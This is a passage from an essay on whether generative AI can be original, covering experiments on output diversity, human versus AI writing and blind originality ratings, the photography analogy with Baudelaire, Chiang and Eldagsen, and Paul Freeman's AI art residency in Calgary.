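A small experiment with weather reports shows why the second step matters. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini for realistic reports from ten cities and measured what share of the weather combinations that actually occurred there appeared in the reports. The share was 21% when the prompt gave only the city and 24% when it included 300 varied examples. It rose to 68% when the program sampled the weather and the model only wrote it up, so the model could describe many more kinds of weather than it chose on its own.

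For web pages, Triaridis and colleagues used a collection of 10,000 simple generated pages and another of 484 more realistic ones. Each model made ten pages for each of 100 briefs. For pictures, they used 50 captions, with ten pictures for each. They also tested a simpler remedy, in which a language model rewrote each caption in ten deliberately different ways. The table shows Vendi scores based on appearance, where 10 would mean the ten works had nothing in common.

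| | Plain prompt | Ten varied rewrites | Mine-Sample-Render |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, GPT-5.5 | 2.45 | not tested | 4.12 |
| Web pages, Kimi K2.6 | 3.15 | not tested | 4.08 |
| Pictures, GPT Image 2 | 2.16 | 4.32 | 6.73 |
| Pictures, MAI-Image-2.5 | 3.77 | 4.55 | 6.68 |
| Pictures, FLUX.2-flex | 3.25 | 4.44 | 6.77 |

The web figures come from the collection of simple pages. With the realistic pages, GPT-5.5 scored 3.46 and Kimi K2.6 hardly improved, reaching 3.24. Oddly, the simpler collection worked better, but it was also much larger.

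The researchers checked that the web pages displayed properly but didn't rate their quality, so some of the added variety could be bad design. In another test, GPT-6 Astra had to build 3D chairs that really fold, and an AI agent rated their quality. Chairs from separate plain requests looked much alike and averaged 82.4. Telling the model to make each chair different from the last increased the variety but lowered the average to 70.8. Mine-Sample-Render produced the most varied chairs, which averaged 83.6. Each group had only 20 chairs, but in this test the method added variety with no sign of a loss in quality.

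### Where a person helps most

A person, like the random draw, can decide what a work will be like before the model starts on it. Li, Hu and colleagues tested this with stories that passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Either a different person or GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. In the mixed versions, people took one role and the model did everything else. Other people rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 7, and the researchers measured how much stories written to the same prompt differed from one another.

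All-AI stories got higher ratings than all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35) but were much more alike, with an average distance of 0.19 against 0.53. A person's contribution had very different effects depending on the role:

| The person's role | Average distance between final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Human reviewers made almost no difference to how varied the stories were, because the model kept most of the story whatever they advised. Human revisers increased variety the most, but their stories had the lowest average rating for creativity, 4.54. Human planning was the best compromise, since it nearly doubled the distance between stories compared with all-AI writing while ratings stayed near the all-AI level. Drafts written by people were initially about as varied as drafts based on human plans, but the model's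 later revisions removed more variety from the human drafts.

An analysis of the edits, also done by an AI, suggests why. About 44% of the model's contributions to all-AI stories were paraphrases. People were more likely than the model to delete parts of the plot or turn them into something else. For example, one person revised a story so that a character was caught at the edge of a cliff instead of falling.

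With about 24 stories per arrangement, the differences in creativity between the four roles weren't statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may revise more boldly. The study also compares many people with one model, so it doesn't show whether plans from several models would have worked as well as plans from several people.

### More variety and more novelty

A set of works can be varied even if each work is familiar. Every attribute in Mine-Sample-Render comes from an existing page, picture or chair. The program can produce a combination that no single source had, which Boden calls combinational creativity, but it can't produce a kind of menu that nobody has designed. Undoing the effects of post-training has a similar limit, because it moves the model back towards the range of writing it learned from.

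Ideas can also become more novel without becoming more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that more specific briefs and better prompts made individual ideas rarer and more novel. Ideas from different models still clustered, mostly around digital technology. Each idea was unusual compared with common knowledge, but much less so compared with the other models' ideas.

The remedies are therefore good evidence against the narrowness claim, if critics mean that models can't produce a wider range than they usually do. They provide almost no evidence against the confinement claim, that models can't leave the space their training data spans. Variety may still help models leave it indirectly, because a search for something new, such as GAVEL's search for board games, needs varied candidates to choose from.

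### The gap that is left

The remaining gap in variety between models and people depends on the task. For fitness products, Deng and colleagues closed it completely by giving the model different people's backgrounds and having it draft varied titles first.

Attempts to restore variety have been less successful with stories. Even in the writing experiment's best arrangement, where a person made both revisions, the stories were 0.40 apart, significantly closer together than the all-human ones. The all-human stories also grew more alike as people revised them, by 0.11 between the first draft and the last. OLMo's base model produced more than enough variety, but its stories were worse. None of these studies shows a model that matches people's variety in fiction while keeping the quality that tuning adds.

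For web pages, the gap that remains between models using Mine-Sample-Render and human designers is unknown. Triaridis and colleagues didn't score any human-designed pages, and their scale differs from the one in Design Creativity Bench. Running Mine-Sample-Render on that benchmark's briefs would show how much of the gap it closes, but nobody seems to have tried it.

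## What readers, viewers and experts judge to be original

Researchers also ask people to judge stories, because embedding distances and word matches don't show whether a story is good. The standard method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, relies on the collective judgment of people who know the field. The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced it in 1982. When some of the works come from machines, researchers also hide the source of each one from the judges.

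The results depend heavily on who judges. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas collected five-sentence stories from 60 people and 60 models. Each story had to use three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", in an unusual way. Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience rated all 431 usable stories as experts, and 96 people without that background rated 273 of them.

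| Average originality rating (out of 5) | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.96 | 2.70 |
| Non-experts | 2.48 | 3.47 |

The experts rated stories as more creative when they differed in meaning from the others written with the same three words. Non-experts rated such stories lower and preferred stories that used a larger number of different words. The models' stories were longer, which helped their ratings among non-experts.

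Expertise may not be the only reason the experts and non-experts disagreed. The experts read every story, while the non-experts read an average of about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, and someone who had read hundreds of them would be more likely to notice than someone who had read a dozen. The experts also guessed correctly 94% of the time whether a person or a model had written a story, even though the authors' names were hidden.

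### What a label changes

People often judge a work partly by who or what they are told made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people saw identical paintings under different labels. They rated the paintings labeled "AI-generated" lower for novelty, as well as for beauty and meaning.

In the largest study of writing, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Readers rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried giving the AI human qualities and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the penalty. They attribute it to readers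 finding the work less authentic.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for an AI byline when 254 people read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human byline and 4.52 with an AI byline. A study of this size could easily fail to distinguish a drop of about 4% from chance, so the result doesn't contradict the larger study. The byline had a much clearer effect on how long readers thought the story took to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for a person and 6 minutes for the AI, and readers who guessed longer times tended to enjoy the story more.

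Even without a label, people form beliefs about who made a work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and guessed which ones a person had made. The median score was 60%. People believed their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people believed this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. Perhaps people take beauty as a sign of a human artist, or perhaps they enjoy a picture more once they have decided a person made it. If the second explanation is even partly right, hiding the label doesn't completely remove the bias.

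### Models trained on one author's books

The best-known blind comparison of literary writing is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers and models received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage by that author.

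The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on chosen examples. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passage the model would have to recreate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model. The writers never judged their own work. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the imitation that better captured the author's voice. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage.

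| | Instructions only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, MFA writers | 27% | 58% |
| Quality, general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Style, MFA writers | 29% | 74% |
| Style, general readers | 51% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which sound more dramatic. If readers choose the model's passage with probability p, the ratio is

odds ratio = (odds of choosing the model) / (odds of choosing the person) = (p / (1 − p))²

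For the MFA writers' judgments of style after fine-tuning, p is 0.74 and the ratio is about 8. That may sound like eight choices to one, but it is just under three to one. (The first column of the table comes from applying this formula in reverse.)

The MFA writers' reversal after fine-tuning is still striking. Before it, they tended to reject passages that an AI detector flagged, partly because they were full of clichés. The detector flagged 97% of the passages that models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. The two sets of passages aren't quite comparable, though, because the first covers 50 authors and three models, while the second covers 30 authors and one model, which wrote a single passage for each.

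A follow-up paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), examined the judges' reasons. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. The MFA writers discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and what particular sentences revealed about a character. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. A reader who wants smooth prose may mark a passage down for the quality that made its author original. Experts can do this too. After learning that some of the passages they preferred came from AI, one MFA writer worried about having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique or something newer".

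These preferences are little help in judging originality, because the task left little room for it. In one pair, a person and a model imitate Marilynne Robinson. Both passages include a longed-for berry, an absent character called Sylvie, and a statue of a woman contrasted with Lot's wife, because the instructions summarised a passage by Robinson. The writer and the model chose the words and rhythm, and the judges of style favoured whichever passage sounded more like an existing author.

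In Boden's terms, a fine-tuned model that wins this contest has explored an author's style very well. The human contestants were exploring it too, and imitation is a common way to learn to write. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote the novelist George Saunders, who teaches creative writing, as saying that students arrive imitating other writers. Some of those students later develop their own styles. The experiment didn't give the people or the models a chance to do that, but a similar one could ask both to write in a voice unlike that of any of the 50 authors and have the same judges compare the results.

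Searching each author's complete works for copied phrases would also help. Chakrabarty and colleagues report finding no verbatim copying and little overlap between each generated passage and the real one. But a fine-tuned model could borrow from elsewhere in an author's books, and Liu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on fiction can make models reproduce long stretches of novels.

### Where professionals agree

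Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that two skilled designers can disagree about a picture without either being wrong. They therefore consider it a mistake to average judges' ratings and treat disagreement as error, as researchers usually do. They hired 28 professionals from Contra, a network of independent creative workers, to judge AI-generated landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The work covered three stages: finding a direction, developing it into a mock-up, and making final corrections.

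At each stage, the professionals compared the outputs of four models in pairs without knowing which model had made each one. They also rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. In all, they made about 15,000 judgments.

The reviewers agreed most about whether an output followed the prompt and whether it had faults such as unreadable text, and less about how it looked. One reviewer called an advertising image by the model Flux 2 Pro "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. The reviewers' scores for its appearance ranged from 1 to 4.

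Agreement also changed from stage to stage. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the reviewers rank the outputs in the same order and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For advertising images, agreement rose from 0.35 at the first stage to 0.55 at the last, as the reviewers turned to details they could check, such as lettering. For landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the last stage, every model produced a working page, so the reviewers chose more by taste.

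Averaging judges' scores can hide originality. Suppose five judges give one poster scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, and another all 3s. Both average 3, but the first is more likely to have tried something unusual. A developer who trains a model to raise the average has no reason to prefer divisive posters, and may well end up with a model that makes safe ones.

The benchmark has only about five judges for each kind of work. It includes no finished work by people for comparison, and none of its three ratings covers originality. Hopkins and colleagues say that no model led in all three stages for any kind of work, but in their table of win rates, Gemini 3 Image comes first for brand images at every stage.

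### Pictures and music

Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) examined originality in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*. Artists and non-artists turned abstract shapes into drawings. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL, after further training on those drawings, generated images from the same shapes, sometimes with a human participant's idea in its prompt.

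The 255 raters were not told who had made the drawings. They rated the artists' drawings as the most creative, followed by the non-artists' drawings, the model's drawings from human ideas, and the model's drawings without human ideas. The model's drawings from human ideas scored close to the non-artists' drawings overall, but lower on originality. When GPT-4o rated the same drawings, it gave the highest originality scores to the model's drawings from human ideas, so it would have been a poor substitute for the human raters.

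The raters scored each drawing separately for liking, vividness, originality, beauty and how curious it made them, but the five scores were so closely correlated that a single underlying score explained about 82% of the variation. Ismayilzada and colleagues found a similar pattern with stories. The experts' ratings for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness were all strongly correlated. A rating for "originality" may therefore largely reflect how much the judge liked the work.

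Benchmark scores suggest that image generators newer than Stable Diffusion XL (2023) still trail award-winning designs in originality, even where they have caught up in other qualities. *DesignTaste* (2026) compares six models, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana Pro, with two collections of award-winning designs. In one collection, GPT-Image-2 scored 10.1 points above the award winners for visual organisation but 14.3 points below them for originality. Originality was the only quality on which all six models trailed the award winners in both collections. This is a demanding comparison, since juries presumably chose many of the winning designs for their originality.

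Blind tests of current music generators mostly measure which song people prefer. In the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), 50 professionals with music-making experience compared unlabelled songs from several systems. They preferred Qwen-Music to Suno V5.5 in 50.3% of comparisons, which is practically a tie. The test included no songs by people, and the professionals weren't asked which songs were more original.

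Other tests ask listeners to tell machine-made songs from human ones. In a blind test by the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of listeners couldn't do so reliably, according to *Dream machine* (2026). A thoroughly conventional song could pass that test, perhaps more easily than an unusual one.

### The personal statements of 372,793 applicants

The clearest evidence that ratings can mislead comes from college admissions. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements that 372,793 applicants to four American universities wrote before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They measured variety at three levels:

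- The words in the later essays were more varied.
- The sentences within each essay covered a narrower range of ideas.
- The essays as wholes were more alike in their themes.

Raters nevertheless found the later essays more creative. The raters included outside experts who study creativity, according to Georgetown University's *AI Is Creative. But Can It Replace Human Creativity?*. Moon and colleagues' analysis suggests that the richer vocabulary raised the ratings more than the narrower ideas lowered them.

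Their explanation is that varied words and varied ideas tend to go together in human writing, so a reader can reasonably treat one as a sign of the other. In the models' writing, the connection was weaker or even reversed. Suppose one applicant writes that defeat taught them resilience, another that a loss forged their tenacity, and a third that failure tempered their resolve. All three express the same idea in different words, but a reader who responds to the wording will give each of them credit for originality.

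A comparison of essays before and after 2022 can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change. Admissions also changed in other ways, notably when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. That ruling could matter because the trends were strongest among applicants from minority groups. But in three controlled experiments that Moon and colleagues ran, using AI also made the words more varied and the ideas less varied.

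This result seriously weakens the case for using ratings to decide whether a model invents or recombines. The raters rewarded familiar ideas put into unfamiliar words, which is one of the easiest kinds of recombination for a language model. Lu and colleagues' Creativity Index has a similar weakness, because new wording raises its score too.

### New to the judge

Judges can only report what is new to them. Someone who has never seen the fifty or so herding games on the App Store could honestly call van Gilst's sheepdog game highly original. Boden's distinction between what is new to one person and what is new to history applies to audiences as well as makers. Experts' ratings are more informative because experts know more of what came before, but no expert has read as much as a language model has trained on.

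Judging works one at a time also hides repetition. Suppose a hundred people each read a different poem from the same model, and every poem compares time to a river. Each reader might find the comparison fresh and give the poem 4 out of 5. The average would be 4, the same as for a hundred poems with different metaphors. Reading more of the works can help, and may have helped the experts who read all 431 stories, but Moon and colleagues' raters still favoured the later essays when they considered many together.

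Ratings are much better evidence of value, the other half of the usual definition of creativity. When trained writers choose a model's passage over another trained writer's 58% of the time, the model has written something that demanding readers think is good. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz for general readers, in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages without labels and 54% preferred the AI's. The passages were short, so the results don't cover plot or character over the length of a novel.

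Blind ratings also leave out anything people value about the maker. One of the MFA writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that readers buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side". For readers who feel that way, an AI label is relevant information about what they are buying, so the lower ratings that follow it aren't simply bias.

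## The comparison with photography

Defenders of generative AI often point out that people once made the same complaints about the camera. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nineteenth-century critics called photography mechanical and artless.
2. Photography became an art anyway, with styles of its own.
3. Critics now call generative AI mechanical and artless.
4. So the critics are probably wrong again.

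The first two premises are true, though photography took decades to win acceptance and did so partly for commercial reasons.

### The case against the camera

The people who first called photography mechanical meant it as praise. In 1835, William Henry Fox Talbot made a crude photograph of his country house and declared the house the first known to have drawn its own picture. The historian Lois Rosson recounts in *What Is AI Doing To Art?* that early promoters said the camera was faster and cheaper than a draughtsman and free of human error.

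In her 1857 essay *Photography*, the English critic Elizabeth Eastlake praised the camera as a recorder of facts. But she thought art depended on what an artist selects and rejects, which she contrasted with "the obedience of the machine".

Charles Baudelaire was more hostile in his review of the Salon of 1859, the official Paris art exhibition. In the translation in Leicaphilia's *Charles Baudelaire Hates Photography*, he called photography art's "most mortal enemy" and said it should go back to being a humble servant of the sciences and arts, like printing or shorthand. He expected that if photography took over even some of art's functions, it would supplant or corrupt the rest, with the public's help. He also mocked people who thought an exact copy of nature was the highest art, and Rosson notes that he didn't accept that photographs were exact copies.

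Melara writes in *Photography and Other Menaces to Nineteenth-Century French Literary and Artistic Traditions* that photography forced critics and artists to defend a definition of art, and that some chose one that included photography.

Eastlake's objection is about what a person can do with a camera, so good photographs can rebut it. Baudelaire's is largely about what cheap pictures do to public taste. Good photographs don't rebut that, because he could have admired a few of them and still disliked the effect of the rest. People who complain today about a flood of generated pictures are making Baudelaire's objection, and one excellent generated picture wouldn't rebut it either.

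### How photographers answered

Photographers replied by showing how much of a picture they chose. In 1857, Oscar Rejlander combined about thirty negatives into *The Two Ways of Life*, an allegory arranged like a history painting. Others posed their sitters as characters from literature or softened the focus until the print resembled a drawing.

The French studio Mayer et Pierson made the same argument in court. It sued to stop other people from selling altered versions of its celebrity portraits, and lost early in 1862 because the court considered photography a chemical process for fixing images with a machine. The studio won on appeal that April. It had called its pictures "photographic drawings" and argued that the photographer set up the shot and then drew the image out in the darkroom, much as an artist works with a pencil.

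The ruling didn't persuade everyone that photographers were artists. In 1899, the photographer Alfred Stieglitz was still complaining that people believed most of the process required little thought. Rosson writes that photographers spent most of the twentieth century convincing museum curators, and that arguments about photography's lack of creative merit faded as it became more profitable. If she is right, critics losing the argument doesn't fully explain why photography was accepted.

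Styles that depended on the camera, such as the sharp close-up and the candid street photograph, mostly became prominent after the period when photographers imitated paintings. Imitative early work is therefore weak evidence about what a medium can do later. Defenders of generative AI can use this point to answer critics who judge it by its first few years, but it doesn't show that better work will follow.

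### AI as a new medium

The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann first used the comparison in his 2001 thesis. In *A Catalog of "AI" Art Analogies*, he argues that a complaint about AI art, such as "you just pushed a button!", may be naive if someone could have made it about photography too. This test helps weed out bad objections, but it doesn't show that generated pictures are any good.

Hertzmann also says the comparison understates the short-term harm to people's careers and leaves out the training data, including where it came from and how its biases affect the pictures. The harm to careers may already be considerable. In *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, Heer (2026) cites a survey by the Association of Illustrators in which 46% of respondents said they had lost work because a client used generative AI instead.

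The philosopher Alice Helliwell goes further in *AI as an Artistic Medium* and argues that artists can work in machine learning as they work in paint or film. She borrows Berys Gaut's condition that a medium becomes an art form when it has artistic properties that other media lack. One of her examples is Mario Klingemann's *Uncanny Mirror* (2018), in which a camera films visitors and a network trained on paintings turns their faces into distorted portraits as they watch.

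Her example of a weaker work is Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a fantasy scene made with the image generator Midjourney, which won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. She considers it a nice picture but not good AI art, because Allen could have made it by other digital means. Helliwell suggests waiting for better examples. Film dates from 1895, and some early films were little more than recorded plays. D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation*, which made much fuller use of the medium, came out in 1915.

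Work does well by Helliwell's standard when it needs the technology, but it isn't necessarily new in any other way. A generated picture in a style nobody had seen before would do badly if someone could also have painted it. *Uncanny Mirror* does well because it responds to each visitor immediately, although its portraits draw on old paintings. She makes a good case that artists have a new means of working, but it would take a separate argument to show that the resulting styles are new.

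Lev Manovich, in *A Medium That Thinks*, compares generative AI with the media he has used over fifty years as an artist, including painting, etching and photography. He thinks no earlier image-making medium offered such a wide range of possible results, but that artists give up control over details to get it. He also calls AI the opposite of the avant-garde, because models learn how things normally look and behave. They can easily put a melting clock in a desert, since both parts are familiar, but Manovich says they have trouble producing a cat chasing a dog. Naming Hokusai in a prompt often adds waves or Mount Fuji, whatever the subject.

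He concludes that image models rarely introduce new visual structures and mostly recombine familiar ones. He gives no counts for the cat and the dog, so it is hard to know how often such a request fails. He also says that giving the model a painting to imitate, instead of the artist's name, partly fixes the Hokusai problem.

Manovich then asks why anyone expects AI to produce radically new styles when contemporary artists have stopped trying to. This is a fair question, but answering it wouldn't settle whether models could produce such styles.

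### Chiang's argument from choices

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang accepts that photography became an art but denies that generative AI will follow it. In his 2024 *New Yorker* essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, he generalizes that "art is something that results from making a lot of choices". In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Chiang estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred. The model has to make the other 9,900. Chiang thinks it can do this by averaging other writers' choices, which produces bland work, or by imitating one writer, which produces derivative work.

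Chiang suspects that photography didn't seem like an artistic medium at first because there appeared to be few choices to make. People gradually discovered how many there were, and he believes that the art lies in those choices. He sees no similar opportunity in a text-to-image generator, since a painter makes far more decisions than a prompt of a few hundred words can contain. But he allows that a person could deserve to be called an artist if they used a program that accepted tens of thousands of words over many sessions and gave them fine control over the image.

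In an interview a year later, *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), Chiang explained the point in terms of controls. A pilot's yoke has to control more kinds of movement than a car's steering wheel. He argued that because pictures can vary in a vast number of ways, software for making them should offer many controls, as Photoshop does, and that a short prompt offers few. He gave the electric guitar as an example of a good new tool, since it made new kinds of music possible but guitarists still had to practise for years. In his view, generative AI promises a large output for a small input, and so dilutes the artist's intention.

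Chiang gives the example of a kiosk where a customer types in an idea for a book. Behind it, a librarian finds the closest existing book, changes the names and hands it over. Chiang says the customer isn't the author. He concedes that real models may not stay so close to an original, but says this doesn't change the ethics. That difference does affect originality, because a model that wrote each sentence afresh could produce a book that wasn't already in the library, even if the customer still couldn't claim to be its author.

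Counting choices is also a rough way to measure a person's contribution. Chiang's essay describes how the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, revising them repeatedly, and kept 20 for an exhibition, or about one in 5,000. By count, choosing one picture from 5,000 is the same as choosing one word from a vocabulary of 5,000, yet the selection probably shaped the exhibition far more than any single word of a prompt did. Photographers depend on the same kind of choice when they take hundreds of pictures and print one.

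Chiang's argument is stronger when applied to the source of the details a person doesn't choose. When someone using generative AI makes few choices, most of the result comes from patterns in earlier work. A photographer also leaves most of the details unchosen, but they come from the scene rather than from earlier photographs. The experiments on mixed human and AI writing suggest that people add the most variety when they plan or revise.

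### Recorded light and learned patterns

Two artists who entered competitions in the wrong category have argued this point in detail. In 2023, Boris Eldagsen won a prize at the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated picture, but refused the prize. In 2024, Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in a category for AI images and won a prize, but the organisers disqualified him.

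The Spanish artist Joan Fontcuberta discussed both pictures in his book *Immagini Latenti* (2026). He proposed calling AI images "algorithmic photography" because the models learned from billions of photographs, which gives their output "photographic DNA". Eldagsen and Astray (2026) reject the name in *A Necessary Critique of Fontcuberta’s Algorithmic Photography*. A photograph starts with light from a real thing reaching a sensor, while a generated picture starts with statistical inference from earlier pictures. Eldagsen says that generated pictures have the look of photographs but not their physical connection with an event. If the look were enough, a photorealistic painting would have to be called "Acrylic Photography".

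The artist Grégory Chatonsky took Fontcuberta's side, with reservations. He accuses Eldagsen and Astray of thinking of AI as a program that carries out written instructions. In his account, an image generator follows routes that nobody planned through a latent space, the continuous space of vectors in which a model represents pictures. He adds that photographs were never reliable proof of anything, and that people should worry about the few companies that control these spaces.

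Eldagsen replied that if the two processes are so different, that is more reason to give them different names. His argument is stronger, since Chatonsky himself writes that photography and AI have "incompatible ontologies", meaning they are different kinds of thing. Eldagsen makes AI pictures himself, which he calls "promptography", and he isn't arguing that AI can't produce art.

Their dispute is mainly about whether a picture is evidence that something happened, but it also bears on whether AI only recombines what exists. Even a bored wedding guest who presses the button without thinking can record a face and a gesture that no earlier picture contains, whereas someone who types a careless prompt gets a picture built from what the model learned from earlier pictures. Helliwell draws a similar contrast between photography, which can show only what is in front of the lens, and AI, which can't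 depart wildly from its dataset. Eldagsen applies the contrast to accidents, which in photography come from bodies, objects and weather, and in AI come from drift within what the model has learned.

The argument from photography has a serious gap. Baudelaire and Eastlake complained that the early camera copied nature, but nobody could accuse it of rearranging older photographs, because it didn't learn from any. So the third premise is only partly true. Critics do call generative AI mechanical, as they did the camera, but they also say it recombines its training data, and the success of photography doesn't refute that.

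Collage and musical sampling are better precedents than photography. Hertzmann includes them in his catalogue and notes that hip-hop showed many people how reusing existing recordings can create new art forms. Defenders of generative AI can cite this precedent without claiming that a model resembles a camera, though in hip-hop a person usually picked the samples and decided how to use them.

The objection about training data has limits too. An abstract painter doesn't record light from anything, yet plenty of abstract paintings were new. Users can also give a model material from outside the dataset, such as their own photographs or drawings. Some gaps in a dataset are easy to fill. Helliwell mentions that image generators have struggled to draw a wine glass full to the brim, probably because few such pictures exist online. A developer could add some, so this is a limit of a particular dataset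 and not of the medium.

### What one success can show

Even without these differences, photography would be only one example, and people remember it because it succeeded. Suppose critics had dismissed twenty new media as mechanical, and four of them became major arts. With no other evidence, we would give the next one a 20% chance of becoming a major art. Someone who remembered only the four successes would conclude that the critics were always wrong.

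Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of the media once dismissed as mechanical, including those since forgotten. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), Chiang offers one candidate for the forgotten group, scanography, which is art made with digital scanners. It has remained a niche genre, and he expects generative AI to have about as much potential for creative writing. In his conversation with Erickson, he adds hypertext fiction, which excited people in the 1980s and 1990s but never really took off. That example shows that enthusiasts can be wrong about a new medium, but it doesn't show that critics were right to call one mechanical.

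Recorded music is a better example for the defenders. According to Hertzmann, musicians' unions in the 1920s and 1930s ran advertisements against "robots" and insisted that recordings weren't really music. But he points out that recording was mainly a way of distributing music, so the parallel is loose.

The argument from photography conflates public acceptance with artistic originality. Few people collect scanographs, but that doesn't make a good one any less original. A popular medium can also produce thousands of nearly identical pictures.

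Its conclusion is also about people who use a tool. Photography shows that a person can make original work with a machine that does most of the drawing. It doesn't show what a model makes on its own, just as Stieglitz's photographs don't show that a security camera can make art. The comparison may even understate what models can do. Claude Fable 5 added a guard dog to a game about raccoons without being asked, and no camera has made a design decision like that.

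### Paul Freeman's billion-pixel pictures

The comparison is most useful when an artist has worked with a machine long enough to develop a practice. Calgary Public Library looked for such a person in February 2026, when it advertised a summer residency for an artist who used AI "ethically as a collaborative partner". LiveWire Calgary's *Local creatives criticize Calgary Public Library’s AI artist-in-residence program* (2026) reported that the residency offered up to $8,000. Hundreds of people commented on the announcement, many angrily. Heer reports that nearly 3,000 signed a petition to halt the programme and that the mayor called it a "terrible idea".

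The library chose Paul Freeman, who had been making pictures with machines since the mid-1990s. Back then he arranged collages on a photocopier, divided the result into a grid and enlarged each piece. He repeated this until the work covered a wall. The copiers added strange marks, which he kept, and he found that older models made the best ones.

For the residency he used an image model in much the same way. He started with a small picture, divided it into four and had the model expand each part, again and again, approving or rejecting the variations at each stage. He calls this "recursive regeneration", according to Calgary Public Library's *Using AI as a Collaborative Tool to Create Artwork*, and each finished work has about a billion pixels.

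To estimate roughly how many choices this could involve, suppose that the first picture has a million pixels and that he enlarges every quarter to a million pixels. Each round then quadruples the number of pixels, so five rounds give 1,024 million. He would process 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 pieces. Even one decision per piece would add up to as many choices as Chiang estimates for a story of nearly 1,400 words. Approving a piece is probably easier than finding the right word, but the process still involves far more choices than writing one short prompt.

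Freeman accepts that the model tends towards the ordinary. "It always wants to make stock photos", he says in LiveWire Calgary's *Calgary Public Library’s AI artist’s controversial residency draws to a close* (2026), and he built his software to push it from typical images towards unusual ones. His account agrees with both the critics' description of the models' defaults and the defenders' claim that a determined user can get away from them.

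Heer had studied Freeman's portfolio before they met and thought that the new work, a surreal mass of insects, clearly came from the same mind. Freeman had developed his method and his taste for overlooked creatures decades before image generators existed, so the model can't have been the source of either. The case therefore shows an artist taking an existing style into a new medium, and doesn't show that the medium can give rise to a new style. Early art photographers were at a similar stage when they carried over the conventions of painting.

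In *Beyond Slop*, the artist and toolmaker Joel Simon argues that prompts work well for things that already have names, such as a "cyberpunk dog on a skateboard", and badly for a style that nobody has yet defined. He thinks of a style as a way of working. Jackson Pollock dripped paint on a canvas on the floor, moving his whole body, and couldn't have described the results to someone else in advance. Simon would like AI tools to allow more of this kind of work.

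Simon has tried to build alternatives. On his site Artbreeder, which began in 2018 as Ganbreeder, people combined pictures and bred more from the results. Early users found strange hybrids that nobody would have thought to ask for. After the site became popular on TikTok in 2020 and added models for portraits, people mostly used it to recreate existing characters. Simon concludes that breeding pictures let people explore but didn't guarantee novelty.

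Simon goes too far when he says that revising a prompt a hundred times won't produce anything novel. Ordinary words can describe something that has no name yet. Freya Holmér's rotating version of Tetris had no name when other people described its rule to their models, and the models built it. A rule is much easier to put into words than a visual style, though, so his point holds better for pictures than for games.

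He also writes that artists who do meaningful work with AI tend to write their own software, which doesn't help the other 99% of users. Freeman's residency suggests that this is changing. He had never opened Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands. Although prompts were a poor way for him to describe a picture, they worked well for describing a tool, and he got Claude, with a little help from ChatGPT, to build software that works with Photoshop and suits his method.

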